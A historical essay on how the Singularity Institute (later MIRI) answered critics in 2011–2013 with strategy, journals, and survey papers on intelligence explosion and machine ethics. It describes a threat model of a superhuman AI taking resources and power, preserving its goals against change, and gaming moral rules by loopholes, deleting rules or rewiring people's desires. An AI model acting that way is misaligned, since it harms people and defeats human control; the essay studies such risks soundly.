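# The Singularity Institute's turn to papers, workshops and mathematical research problems, 2011–2013

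## The Singularity Institute and the complaints against it up to early 2011

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity. It warned that machines more capable than people could wipe out humanity, and it looked for ways to make such machines safe. In January 2013 it took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For its first ten years the Institute did most of its work outside universities and academic journals. In 2010 and early 2011 several people who took its subject seriously, including its former director of research, complained that outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was right.

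### Founding and early work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded the Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute said in its tax filings until 2006 that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky had spent the two years before the founding writing designs for a superhuman AI and a plan for reaching the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. In 2001 the Institute began work on Flare, a programming language meant to help build that AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

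Safety became a priority gradually. Yudkowsky (2001) self-published nearly 300 pages on the problem in *Creating Friendly AI*. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he later wrote that noticing the problem had not made him stop. He had not wanted to lose momentum towards the Singularity or give up being able to say he was ready to start coding, and he had not grasped "on a gut level" that the outcome could kill him. Over those years he came to accept that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The filings changed more slowly. From 2007 they referred to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI, and from 2010 to developing the theory of safe AI and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology in general.

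Most of the Institute's visible work by 2010 was outreach. It held the first Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of intelligence, at Stanford in May 2006 and held one every year through 2012. Reason (2007) reported about 600 attendees at the second. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion site about clear thinking, from essays he had written for the economist Robin Hanson's blog. These essays, known as the Sequences, brought in many of the Institute's recruits. The Institute's research record was thinner, consisting mainly of papers on its own website, some conference work, and two chapters by Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 academic collection.

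### The core argument

Three terms recur in the Institute's writing. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in machine intelligence once machines can improve their own design. *Friendly AI* was the Institute's name for a very capable AI whose goals stay compatible with human values as it changes itself.

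Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who both worked for the Institute, later summarized the core of the argument in two sentences. They traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about it between 1959 and 1970. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

1. People will probably build an AGI at some point in the next century.
2. Designing AI is itself intellectual work, so an AGI could improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and an intelligence explosion could follow.
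3. The resulting machine could be so much more powerful than humans that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals.
4. Those goals will probably conflict with human values unless the designers have taken great care, because human values are complicated and most possible goals leave them out.
5. Someone therefore has to work out how to build a Friendly AI before anyone builds an AGI without knowing how.

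The machine in this story is dangerous if its goals differ from people's and it has a use for the matter and energy they live on, even if it has no hostility toward them. The last step also requires more than good initial goals, since a machine that keeps rewriting its own code has to keep the same goals through every rewrite. The Institute's staff regarded how to achieve this as one of their main theoretical questions.

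A charity that asks for money on these grounds needs a sixth step in its argument, that donating to it makes the bad outcome less likely. Some critics disputed the argument about AI, while others accepted most of it but disputed the sixth step.

### Kruel and Goertzel: where is the argument?

In the summer of 2010, Alexander Kruel, a German reader of LessWrong who posted there as XiXiDu, asked why he should believe the Institute's claims. He wrote that he could follow the reasoning but could not judge it. The estimates depended on one another, and he could find no data supporting them. He objected that people were giving considerable sums even though no third party had examined the claims and no journal had reviewed them. He also asked why well-informed people such as Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky seemed much less alarmed than Yudkowsky. Kruel told other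 commenters that he donated to the Institute himself.

Kruel's post drew more than 600 comments. Yudkowsky replied that Kruel's clever friends and favorite authors fell far short of LessWrong's standards of rationality, so their disagreement should not count for much. This was a poor answer because Kruel's difficulty was that he could not check such claims. Another commenter gave a better answer, that nobody can destroy the world as an experiment, so the evidence has to come from reasoning based on known facts. This is true, but it makes it more important to write the reasoning down so that strangers can check it.

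Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, said that nobody had. He had known the Institute for a decade, and *Creating Friendly AI* quotes him calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". In 2008 the Institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build an AGI. He held the title of director of research at the Institute while it supported OpenCog, though that was the only research he directed. When the Institute dropped OpenCog, he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. In October 2010, after commenters on his blog told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everybody, he replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

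Goertzel used the term "Scary Idea" for the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably safe or something close to it, is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but objected to "highly likely". He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for the claim, so he put one together from what he had heard people at the Institute say. It had four premises: a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans; human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon drift into something with no respect for people; once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" (a sudden, massive gain in intelligence) is fairly likely; and a takeoff from any design not proved Friendly would probably end badly.

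He accepted that the conclusion made sense given the premises, then assessed the premises. He found the point about random minds plausible but not certain, since great intelligence might bring some fellow feeling. In a later exchange, quoted in the LessWrong draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, he added that the point was irrelevant because nobody proposes to build a random mind. Human values seemed robust to him because they had already changed a great deal and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He said he had no strong sense of the odds of a good outcome from a machine that was apparently but not provably friendly.

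Goertzel also doubted that anyone could deliver provable safety. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Nobody knew how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a mathematically exact goal that a proof could address. He also suspected that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow a proof, but it needed far too much computation to build. He proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study how they behaved, and use the findings to decide what to do next.

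As Goertzel saw, whether that plan is sensible depends almost entirely on the premise about takeoff. People can learn from early systems if they improve slowly, but if one of them can take off without warning, the experiment itself could cause the disaster. Neither he nor the Institute had much evidence either way.

LessWrong readers argued over the essay at length. One defended something like Goertzel's hope about fellow feeling, arguing that a very intelligent machine would see how much it could gain from long cooperation with people. Others replied that trading with a less capable partner is better than ignoring it, but that a machine would do better still by converting the partner if it could easily turn the partner's raw materials into something more productive. The usual argument for trade leaves that option out. This is a good reply, but it was made in a comment thread, which is roughly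 what Goertzel was complaining about.

Days after the essay appeared, Kruel quoted Goertzel's remark that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely, in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (1 November 2010). He asked the Institute, or anyone else who believed the Scary Idea, to state "concisely and mathematically" the decision procedure that had made Friendly AI their top priority, to give their probabilities, and to explain where the numbers came from.

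### Could anyone tell whether the Institute was helping?

Other critics worried more about the organization than about the argument. Jonah S., a graduate student in mathematics, argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that the Institute might be doing harm. Yudkowsky had said publicly that if he died, a colleague would have the task of recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky who could take over the project, and that he currently knew of nobody else who could take it over. Jonah S. wrote that listeners could not verify such claims, tended to hear them as grabs for status, and then thought less of the whole subject of human extinction. He advised donors to withhold donations until the staff took more care.

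In *Transparency and Accountability*, posted on 21 August 2010, he argued that charities should open themselves to scrutiny because it is harder to fool others than to fool oneself. He offered the Institute $2,000 if it could earn two stars within a year from GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends a few to donors. A reply on the Institute's behalf welcomed the idea but said that GiveWell did not know how to evaluate work on reducing the risk of extinction objectively, and "neither do we, at least not directly". One commenter compared the work to the Manhattan Project, whose value nobody could have measured in cities destroyed per year while it was under way. In 2014 Jonah S. added notes to both posts saying that the Institute had changed substantially and that his criticisms no longer applied.

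Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, gave his first opinion of the Institute in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that he did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, he explained that projects that expect some tangible result in the short or medium term are "more prone to reality checks", and that he thought them more likely to succeed. The arguments he had heard for charities working to prevent extinction bothered him because they would have sounded equally good whatever the facts, the specific proposal or the people involved.

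He also invoked *Pascal's Mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises such a vast reward that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Nick Beckstead, a reader, objected that small chances are often worth acting on. One vote in a swing state has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, and people reasonably vote. Likewise, a one in ten million chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which on average lowers the risk by one in a billion, would be worth paying for. Karnofsky answered that he did not object to acting on small probabilities. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no figure he could trust for the Institute's chance of success, and he would not accept the size of the possible benefit as making up for that.

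### GiveWell's interview of February 2011

In February 2011 Karnofsky raised his doubts with Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. Karnofsky's notes of the conversation, which Murray and chief operating officer Amy Willey corrected, show how small the organization was.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, salary | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar (president), salary | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, salary | about $50,000 |
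| Anna Salamon, salary | $36,000 |
| Program for visiting fellows | about $15,000 a month |
| Total spending | around $500,000 a year |
| Income over the previous year | $500,000–700,000 |

Those four were the full-time employees. Murray and two others received room and board and $1,500 a month. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000, between a third and a half of the year's income. The Institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, according to Timelines.

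The staff were working on a wide range of projects. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. Vassar wanted to gather a panel of experts to make sense of confusing scientific literature, starting with topics such as nutrition. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the Institute's ideas into academic publications. The staff had no immediate plans that needed more money, though they thought a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky still had to decide what to tell people who already gave.

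He accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one, if it came first, would do astronomical good, but he doubted that this team's work made the good outcome more likely. The people who seemed best placed to judge mostly ignored the Institute or disagreed with it, and many of the impressive people who spoke at its Summits did not endorse its mission. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as supporters. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and had found none.

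Karnofsky then said he would be impressed by patents, publications or commercially viable inventions. The Institute had few of these, and he doubted the relevance of its publications because they were in philosophy. He argued that people with rare insight and ability ought to be able to turn them into achievements that others recognize, though he did not claim that making AI safe required such achievements. Trying to produce them would also let the staff hold themselves accountable "to something other than your own intuitions". In other words, he wanted a *feedback loop*, a regular outside result, such as a failed test or a rejected paper, that can show an organization it is wrong.

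The staff replied that they were already challenging themselves in this way, for example by pushing into traditional academic journals. They said they had little to show so far, partly because they had changed direction so often. Flare might have been impressive, but Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky said that he understood and that, as an outsider, he would wait for the achievements.

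The Institute and Karnofsky disagreed about patents and products. The Institute wanted Friendly AI to come before the unfriendly kind, so publishing knowledge that was generally useful for building AGI could work against its mission. Karnofsky suggested harmless fields such as speech recognition and translation, where success would bring in money and prestige and would be a hard test of the team. He doubted that the risks outweighed the benefits. The staff said they were still discussing the matter. Their worry was coherent, but it ruled out patents and products, the kind of success that is hardest to fake, and left the Institute relying mostly on academic publication to show its ability.

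Publication was a weaker test for Karnofsky's purpose. Journal reviewers can find that an argument is muddled or already known, but their approval does not show that the work makes a catastrophe less likely. The staff's stated reasons for wanting to publish were mainly prestige and engagement with other thinkers.

At the end of the interview, Karnofsky said his best next step was to talk to Tallinn. They corresponded that May and June, and GiveWell (2011) posted the exchange. In it, Tallinn said he knew little about the Institute's research output. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place, and he wanted to see more tools that would make AGI development safer. Karnofsky gave his full verdict in a May 2012 essay.

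### An argument about journals

Muehlhauser, who was not yet on the staff, argued early in 2011 that the Institute should publish in journals. He had quit his job in IT to write about Friendly AI, and had read most of the literature on machine ethics, the closest academic field. He thought that field was still behind where Yudkowsky had been in 2001, and he partly blamed the Institute. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* he wrote that the Institute had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals, "unlike almost every other 10-year research institute". He argued that journal papers would reassure donors, make the Institute look less like a cult and spare it from repeatedly answering the same elementary questions. They would also invite criticism, some of it useful.

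Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to illustrate the problem. The paper proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Philosophers had already written a large literature on what a fully informed person would want, but Yudkowsky coined new terms instead of using theirs. He also failed to distinguish, as philosophers do, between being mistaken about the means to an end and changing the end itself. Someone who picks the wrong box while looking for a diamond is mistaken about the means, whereas someone who grows up and stops caring about diamonds has changed the end. Muehlhauser thought a reviewer would reject the paper at that point.

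Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He suggested in the comments that anyone who published a paper in a philosophy journal would then have to write a separate essay for people who actually wanted to understand the ideas. He cared about reaching the general public and competent AGI researchers. Muehlhauser answered that those researchers read journals too. But on 10 April 2011 he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a list of objections he had since come across and thought pretty good. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, reviewers were biased and disliked novelty, and papers that authors simply put on the web seemed to have attracted more attention and done more good.

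## The 2011 plan, new managers and the push to publish

In August 2011 the Institute released its first strategic plan. Muehlhauser had arrived that April as an unpaid intern, and he spent more than a hundred hours on the plan, working through it with everyone in the organization. By November he was running the Institute. Over the next two years he put its administration in order and submitted much more of its work for academic peer review.

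### The August 2011 plan

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has three strategies: solving open research problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields, bringing in more people and money, and making the organization work better. The staff also chose four priorities for 2011–2012. The top priority was "public-facing research on creating a positive singularity", meaning papers for outsiders on how the arrival of smarter-than-human machines could go well. The others were, in order, outreach and fundraising, better management, and the Singularity Summit.

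The staff gave two reasons for publishing. New research would make direct progress on the mission, and it would make the Institute more credible, which would help it raise money and work with the most talented researchers. These aims do not always favor the same paper, because a clear restatement of an old argument can win credibility without solving anything. The staff listed "public-facing academic deliverables" under the strategy for gathering people and money, next to the Summit and LessWrong, so they saw academic papers at least partly as outreach.

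The plan has no measurable targets for research. Its first research task is to "clarify the open problems", because the staff did not yet have a list that an outsider could work from. They set no number of papers and no date for solving or even stating a problem, and they did not describe any result that would count as failure. They were far more exact about administration, promising five independent board members, audited accounts, a conflict-of-interest policy, and work logs that the board could read. Their spending plans were also specific. With a steady income, they would invite four to eight more research associates, who were outside researchers affiliated with the Institute. With another $500,000 a year, they would hire two full-time researchers, run a summer program for olympiad-level students, and offer prizes. Karnofsky had asked in February for a feedback loop, and the plan gave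 something like one to the managers but not to the researchers.

One commenter on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the LessWrong post that announced the plan, argued that the Institute should state its problems formally before offering prizes for them, since mathematicians care less about cash than about a good open problem. The Institute replied that this work had begun. Another commenter wanted the staff to debate Karnofsky and other informed critics directly. The Institute replied that it had an internal list of papers that would answer many objections, but did not want to be sidetracked into responding to everyone. A donor who had been disappointed by the GiveWell interview gave another $500 because of the plan.

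### A new director and sceptical questions

At the end of the summer the Institute hired Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman as researchers and Louie Helm as director of development. Vassar, who was leaving to start a medical company, gave up his salary but kept the title of president. In November Muehlhauser became executive director, and within hours he invited questions on LessWrong. He was young and had no university degree, and Danaylov (2012) discussed this criticism with him in the interview *Luke Muehlhauser*.

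In the thread *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*, one reader asked what the director would do about the Institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". The thread also includes a remark that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research. If that was true, it was a problem for the plan, which relied on professors to find recruits.

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser replied in December that the shortage of journal papers had once been his own biggest worry. He now thought that most of the Institute's output should be blog posts and working papers, because journals took four months to two years and the Institute wanted to solve problems quickly. His model was the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Tim Gowers posted a hard problem on his blog and 27 people solved it in 37 days, in about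 800 comments. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong had already done something similar, though more slowly, with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. But Gowers started with an exact problem, whose proof mathematicians could check, and the Institute did not yet have exact problems for most of its subject.

Kruel asked what the Institute would have someone as able as the mathematician Terence Tao work on if that person offered to help for free. Muehlhauser listed several problems, including how an agent can make the best decisions when it can rewrite the code it uses to decide, and how an AI can keep the same goals when its picture of the world changes. Muehlhauser said the staff would like to write these problems up in full technical detail but lacked the researchers and the money.

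In the comments on Muehlhauser's 2011 post, which he published as lukeprog, a reader called multifoliaterose objected that such problems were too vague for even the best researchers to make progress on. Muehlhauser answered with recent papers by Daniel Dewey, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and by Bill Hibbard on one of the problems, how to build an agent that cares about the outside world and not just about its reward signal. The reply was fair because it showed that people could work on the problem, though Dewey was the only one he identified as an associate of the Institute.

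Another commenter, bryjnar, asked where the progress was and suggested that submitting work to a journal would itself make it more rigorous. Muehlhauser agreed. He thought "you don't publish enough research" might be many people's real reason for rejecting the Institute, and he estimated that 30 to 40 papers had yet to be written up. He was writing up the basics first because nobody had summarized them well. Kruel predicted that the Institute would judge most real progress too dangerous to release, but Muehlhauser said quite a lot of the research could be done openly. He ruled out experiments with AI for the time being, calling them a diversion from the theoretical problems, so experiments would not provide an outside check on the Institute's work.

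### Accounts, donors and reports

Muehlhauser acknowledged that the management reforms were basic. He pointed out that a donor database, staff work logs, expense tracking and proper bookkeeping were all in a beginner's handbook. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers, most said the Institute had never asked for their advice. Gerard (2012), in *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, thought this was normal, having watched several small charities, including Wikimedia UK, take years to become competent. He judged that the Institute had done little in about ten years while rich supporters such as Thiel kept it going.

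By May 2012 the Institute had responded to the earlier theft by consolidating its bank accounts and having three or four people check them regularly. The staff published monthly progress reports. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that they now tracked the costs and predicted benefits of all major projects, and that 2012 had been their best year for fundraising. The audit promised in the plan took longer. A reader commenting on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* in 2012 had looked for an outside audit with a friend who was studying accounting. They found no sign of one, and the friend said he would never give to an organization that hadn't been audited.

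A donor could now be more confident that the Institute would not lose the money, but this did not show whether its research was any good. The Institute could offer its publications as evidence of that.

### Counting the papers

In the same newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined, except that some had slipped into 2013. This is true if the count includes publications by the Institute's associates as well as its staff.

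The Institute's own list, in the LessWrong post *Three new papers on AI risk*, has five peer-reviewed publications for 2000–2011, four by Yudkowsky and one by Dewey. Three were book chapters, two were papers at an AGI conference, and none was in a journal. The Institute first expected eight for 2012, but publishers delayed several. A later update lists a different eight, four by associates and four by research fellows, who were staff, so the staff only equaled their total for 2000–2011.

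Even the count of four staff papers overstates the staff's output, because three are by Kaj Sotala, alone or with a co-author, and the Institute hired him only in late 2012. Two of the four associates' papers are by Hibbard, whom the Institute announced as an associate in December, after the conference had accepted them. Without Sotala and Hibbard, three papers remain. Part of the increase came from recruiting people who already published. That is a reasonable way to build a research group, but it makes the increase a poorer measure of the work of people who were there before.

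Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also contributed to the 2012 papers. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote one with Shulman, and his colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote another with Sotala. FHI lists the paper by Shulman and Bostrom among its own publications, so both organizations took credit for it.

The table combines the 2012 list with the papers in MIRI's review of its 2013 research. It leaves out the mathematical papers, which Muehlhauser reviewed separately.

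| Venue, 2012–2013 | Papers | Authors | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume | 4 | Staff 3; an associate with an outside academic 1 | Peer review, plus signed commentaries on three chapters |
| Journals | 5 published, 2 under review | Sotala 2; staff with FHI 4; an associate with an outside academic 1 | Referees chosen by the journal |
| AGI-12 conference | 3 | Associates 3 | A committee made up mainly of AGI and AI researchers |
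| Beyond AI conference | 1 | Staff with FHI 1 | Conference referees |
| The Institute's own reports | 4 | Staff, associates and commissioned authors | None required |

Even this total slightly overstates the Institute's new work, because Yudkowsky's chapter in the Springer volume is an abridged version of one he published in 2008. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Yampolskiy and Fox, appears in the Institute's lists for both 2012 and 2013, but the table counts it once. The clearest gain is in journals, where the Institute had no papers before 2012 and four that year.

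### Who the referees were

Journals probably gave the most independent review. Two of the four papers in 2012 went to philosophical journals, *Topoi* and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and Sotala's two went to the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. Their editors could call on philosophers and cognitive scientists with no stake in the Institute, who can judge an argument about ethics or evolution well but are less likely to know how fast software will improve.

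The Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, brought together believers and doubters. The editors printed short signed replies after most chapters, so readers could see the disagreement, which anonymous review does not allow. Hanson replied to Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and the philosopher Colin Allen replied to Yudkowsky. The section called "Skepticism" includes a chapter arguing that belief in the Singularity is "fideistic", or based on faith. Michael Anissimov, the Institute's media director, wrote one of the replies to it. Still, many of the contributors and commentators had been writing about the Singularity for years, and an editor would naturally have chosen similar people as referees.

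The AGI conference of December 2012 (AGI-12), which FHI hosted in Oxford, drew on an even smaller circle. Bach, Goertzel and Iklé edited the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), and accepted 34 of 80 submissions, on condition that each paper contribute to the development of AGI. Helm sat on the program committee, as did well-known AI researchers such as Rich Sutton, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Alex Altair, a research fellow at the Institute at some point in these years, was one of five additional reviewers. The panel was not made up of Institute loyalists, since Goertzel had publicly attacked the Institute's central claim two years earlier. But everyone on it had agreed to review for a conference on building thinking machines, so their approval was weak evidence of what the rest of the AI field thought.

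The Institute could release its own reports without outside approval. In the December 2011 comments, a reader called Dr_Manhattan proposed a review network with FHI, and Muehlhauser said that the associates already did some of this. Dr_Manhattan advised listing the reviewers' names on each paper so that strangers could see that someone had checked it. A report could still appear in a journal after its release. *Physica Scripta* received one of the 2013 reports, a survey of proposed responses to AGI risk, in April 2014 and published it that December.

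### The prize at AGI-12

The Institute also offered outsiders $1,000 for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI at either AGI-12 or AGI Impacts, a companion conference on the effects of AGI. It named the award the Turing Prize, after Alan Turing, but the prize has no connection with the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (2013), a notice from the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, lists the criteria as raising awareness of the problem of making AGI safe and making technical progress on it.

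Hibbard, a retired senior scientist at Wisconsin, won with *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. He reasoned that a very capable AI will have to learn its own model of the world, because no programmer can supply a complete one. It may then act in ways its designers never intended. He proposed an agent that first builds the model and then uses it to choose actions, and argued that this avoids some known kinds of unintended behavior.

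The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced both the prize and Hibbard's appointment as a research associate. The institute had found and recruited a capable outsider, as the plan intended, but this also added the outside work it had rewarded to its own publication count. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard wrote that the paper had "since been largely forgotten". He took some satisfaction in finding similar ideas in a new book by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher.

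### What the referees could check

Kruel had complained in 2010 that no third party had examined the Institute's claims. By the end of 2013 a few dozen people probably had. A paper accepted for publication had at least passed the kind of review that Muehlhauser had expected *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to fail.

Armstrong and Sotala's paper for the Beyond AI conference compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than three years later, Grace (2016), a researcher on AI forecasting, reported an error in it, and the Institute's announcement of the paper now carries a note that the findings rest on a mistake in the dataset. The Institute had put the predictions online, where anyone could examine them. For catching an error like this, that was more useful than the conference's approval, because referees seldom rebuild an author's data.

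Referees also could not test the premises about the future. A referee who accepted a paper on the intelligence explosion judged it worth discussing, but might have thought its conclusion quite unlikely.

The Institute mostly did not submit for peer review the work that might have shown unusual technical ability. Muehlhauser described timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how to choose when others can predict the choice, as the Institute's major public technical breakthrough. In 2012 it still had no full write-up that most researchers in the field could follow, and the Institute had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write one for a leading journal. None of the reviewed papers in the table presents it. Karnofsky wanted to know whether Yudkowsky could do original research that specialists would respect, and the new publications gave little evidence either way.

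The Institute had no measure of whether its papers were making a catastrophe less likely. In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that he could offer only his impressions, a few conversations and some web traffic as evidence of how well the year's expository and strategic papers had met their goals. He suggested surveying the people the Institute hoped to influence. A survey would show whether they had read the papers and changed their minds, but not whether their new views were correct.

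## The survey papers and the evidence for an intelligence explosion

In 2010 Kruel and Goertzel both asked to see the Institute's argument set out with its evidence. In 2012 and 2013 its staff, in one case with a colleague at FHI, published four works that do much of this. One surveys the whole argument. The others cover the values a machine would need, past predictions of when AI will arrive, and how fast a self-improving machine could grow.

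### The whole argument in one chapter

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) for the Springer volume that Eden and colleagues edited. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that, if it arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would do enormous good.

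Muehlhauser and Salamon had no model of how AI research progresses to support their claim about timing. They listed things that could slow it, such as an end to the steady improvement of computer chips or a shortage of easy discoveries. Other things could speed it up, such as better algorithms, larger collections of data, progress in neuroscience and the money to be made. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that AI would come within a few decades, or that it would not come this century. They conceded that this judgment was reasonable but not scientific, because technological forecasting was not advanced enough.

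The case for superhuman AI starts from a comparison between brains and computers. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought it unlikely that people are close to the highest possible intelligence, since they may simply be the first species to evolve enough of it to build a civilization. They listed seven advantages that a machine mind would have:

- It could run on far more hardware than fits in a skull.
- Its signals could travel much faster than nerve impulses.
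- It could work through long chains of steps quickly, which slow neurons cannot do.
- It could copy itself, with all its knowledge, as fast as hardware became available.
- It or its programmers could edit its code directly.
- Its copies could share exactly the same goals and so cooperate better than people do.
- It could avoid many of the errors of reasoning that people are prone to.

A machine with some of these advantages might become better than its makers at designing AI. Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so the machine would also have a reason to improve itself, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.

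Muehlhauser and Salamon reasoned in the same way about what such a machine would do. Whatever its final goal, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps that goal unchanged and gains more resources. People could not bargain with it to spare them or the things they value, because it could produce anything they offered more efficiently itself. This argument assumes that the AI is an agent pursuing goals in the world, an assumption Karnofsky attacked in 2012.

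The chapter is weakest where it moves from a better designer to an explosion. The seven advantages are good reasons to think that a machine could end up far more capable than people, but they do not show that it would get there quickly. That depends on whether, as the machine improves itself, its ability to find further improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave no estimate of this.

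It is also hard to say what could prove them wrong. If 2100 came without human-level AI, they might still have been right to call the chance substantial, since they put no number on it. Smaller claims, such as those about the speed of nerve impulses, are easier to check, but few sceptics disputed them.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson's reply follows the chapter in the volume, and a later LessWrong post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reproduces it in full. Hanson thought most of the detail about AI had little to do with what really worried Muehlhauser and Salamon, and he did not argue about the forecasts.

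Hanson pointed to three long trends: humanity's total power has grown, its growth has sped up, and people's values have changed faster when their power has grown faster. Lifespans have stayed the same or lengthened, so people now see more change than their ancestors did and overlap with younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. Hanson quoted the chapter's passage about the danger of AI with "descendants" in place of the machines, and it still made sense. He argued that Muehlhauser and Salamon had described an old conflict between parents and children, and that it makes little difference whether the children are humans or machines.

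Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted machines with transparent designs and clearly defined goals, and slower progress in AI until someone knew how to build them. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism" because it gives up growth in return for complete control over values, which is much more than the modest success parents have always had in passing on theirs. He doubted that it could work, because transparent designs would have to be among the first efficient kinds of AI, and either every team would have to adopt good values or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. He was wary of the power this would take, but granted that the idea deserved a place among the options.

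The person who posted the reply gave a quick answer for the pair, saying that a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design can be called our descendant, but nobody concludes that we should treat it like a child. Someone also has to give the machine goals, so if choosing friendly ones is brainwashing, choosing unfriendly ones is too. A commenter added that human generations have quarreled over gods and enemies, while a machine might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer parts, which is a much bigger difference. If Hanson expected machines to have values closer to ours than that, he disagreed about a fact and should have argued for it.

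This seems right to me as far as the analogy goes, because a child inherits most of its nature from its parents, while a machine has only what its design and training put there. But it doesn't answer Hanson's political objection. A plan in which the first team stops every other team needs to explain who gets that power and what keeps them from abusing it, and Muehlhauser and Salamon did not supply that explanation.

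### Why simple moral goals go wrong

Hanson's critics assumed that a machine's values could differ greatly from human ones. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that this could happen even if the designers meant well, because nobody knows how to write human values down. The paper appears in the Springer volume as *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*.

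They avoided the word "intelligence", since people tend to assume that an intelligent being will also be honest and modest. They wrote instead of a "machine superoptimizer", which is very good at achieving its goals, whatever those are. To show why the choice of goal matters, they imagined a Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The genie has enormous power and takes every word literally. It announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. Philosophers have found repugnant consequences in every moral theory proposed so far, so none of these theories would be a safe answer.

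Muehlhauser and Helm then tried out several goals on the superoptimizer.

| Goal | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximize pleasure | Fill the universe with tiny minds, each repeating one moment of bliss |
| Minimize human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people to want only to lie on the ground |
| Obey a rule such as "do not harm humans" | Find a loophole, delete the rule, or build another machine without it |
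| Learn ethics from examples | Learn some other pattern that happens to fit the examples |

A machine that counts satisfied desires can score higher by changing people's desires than by changing the world, because no world can satisfy all the desires people already have. People's preferences are inconsistent, since they choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and one person's wishes often conflict with another's.

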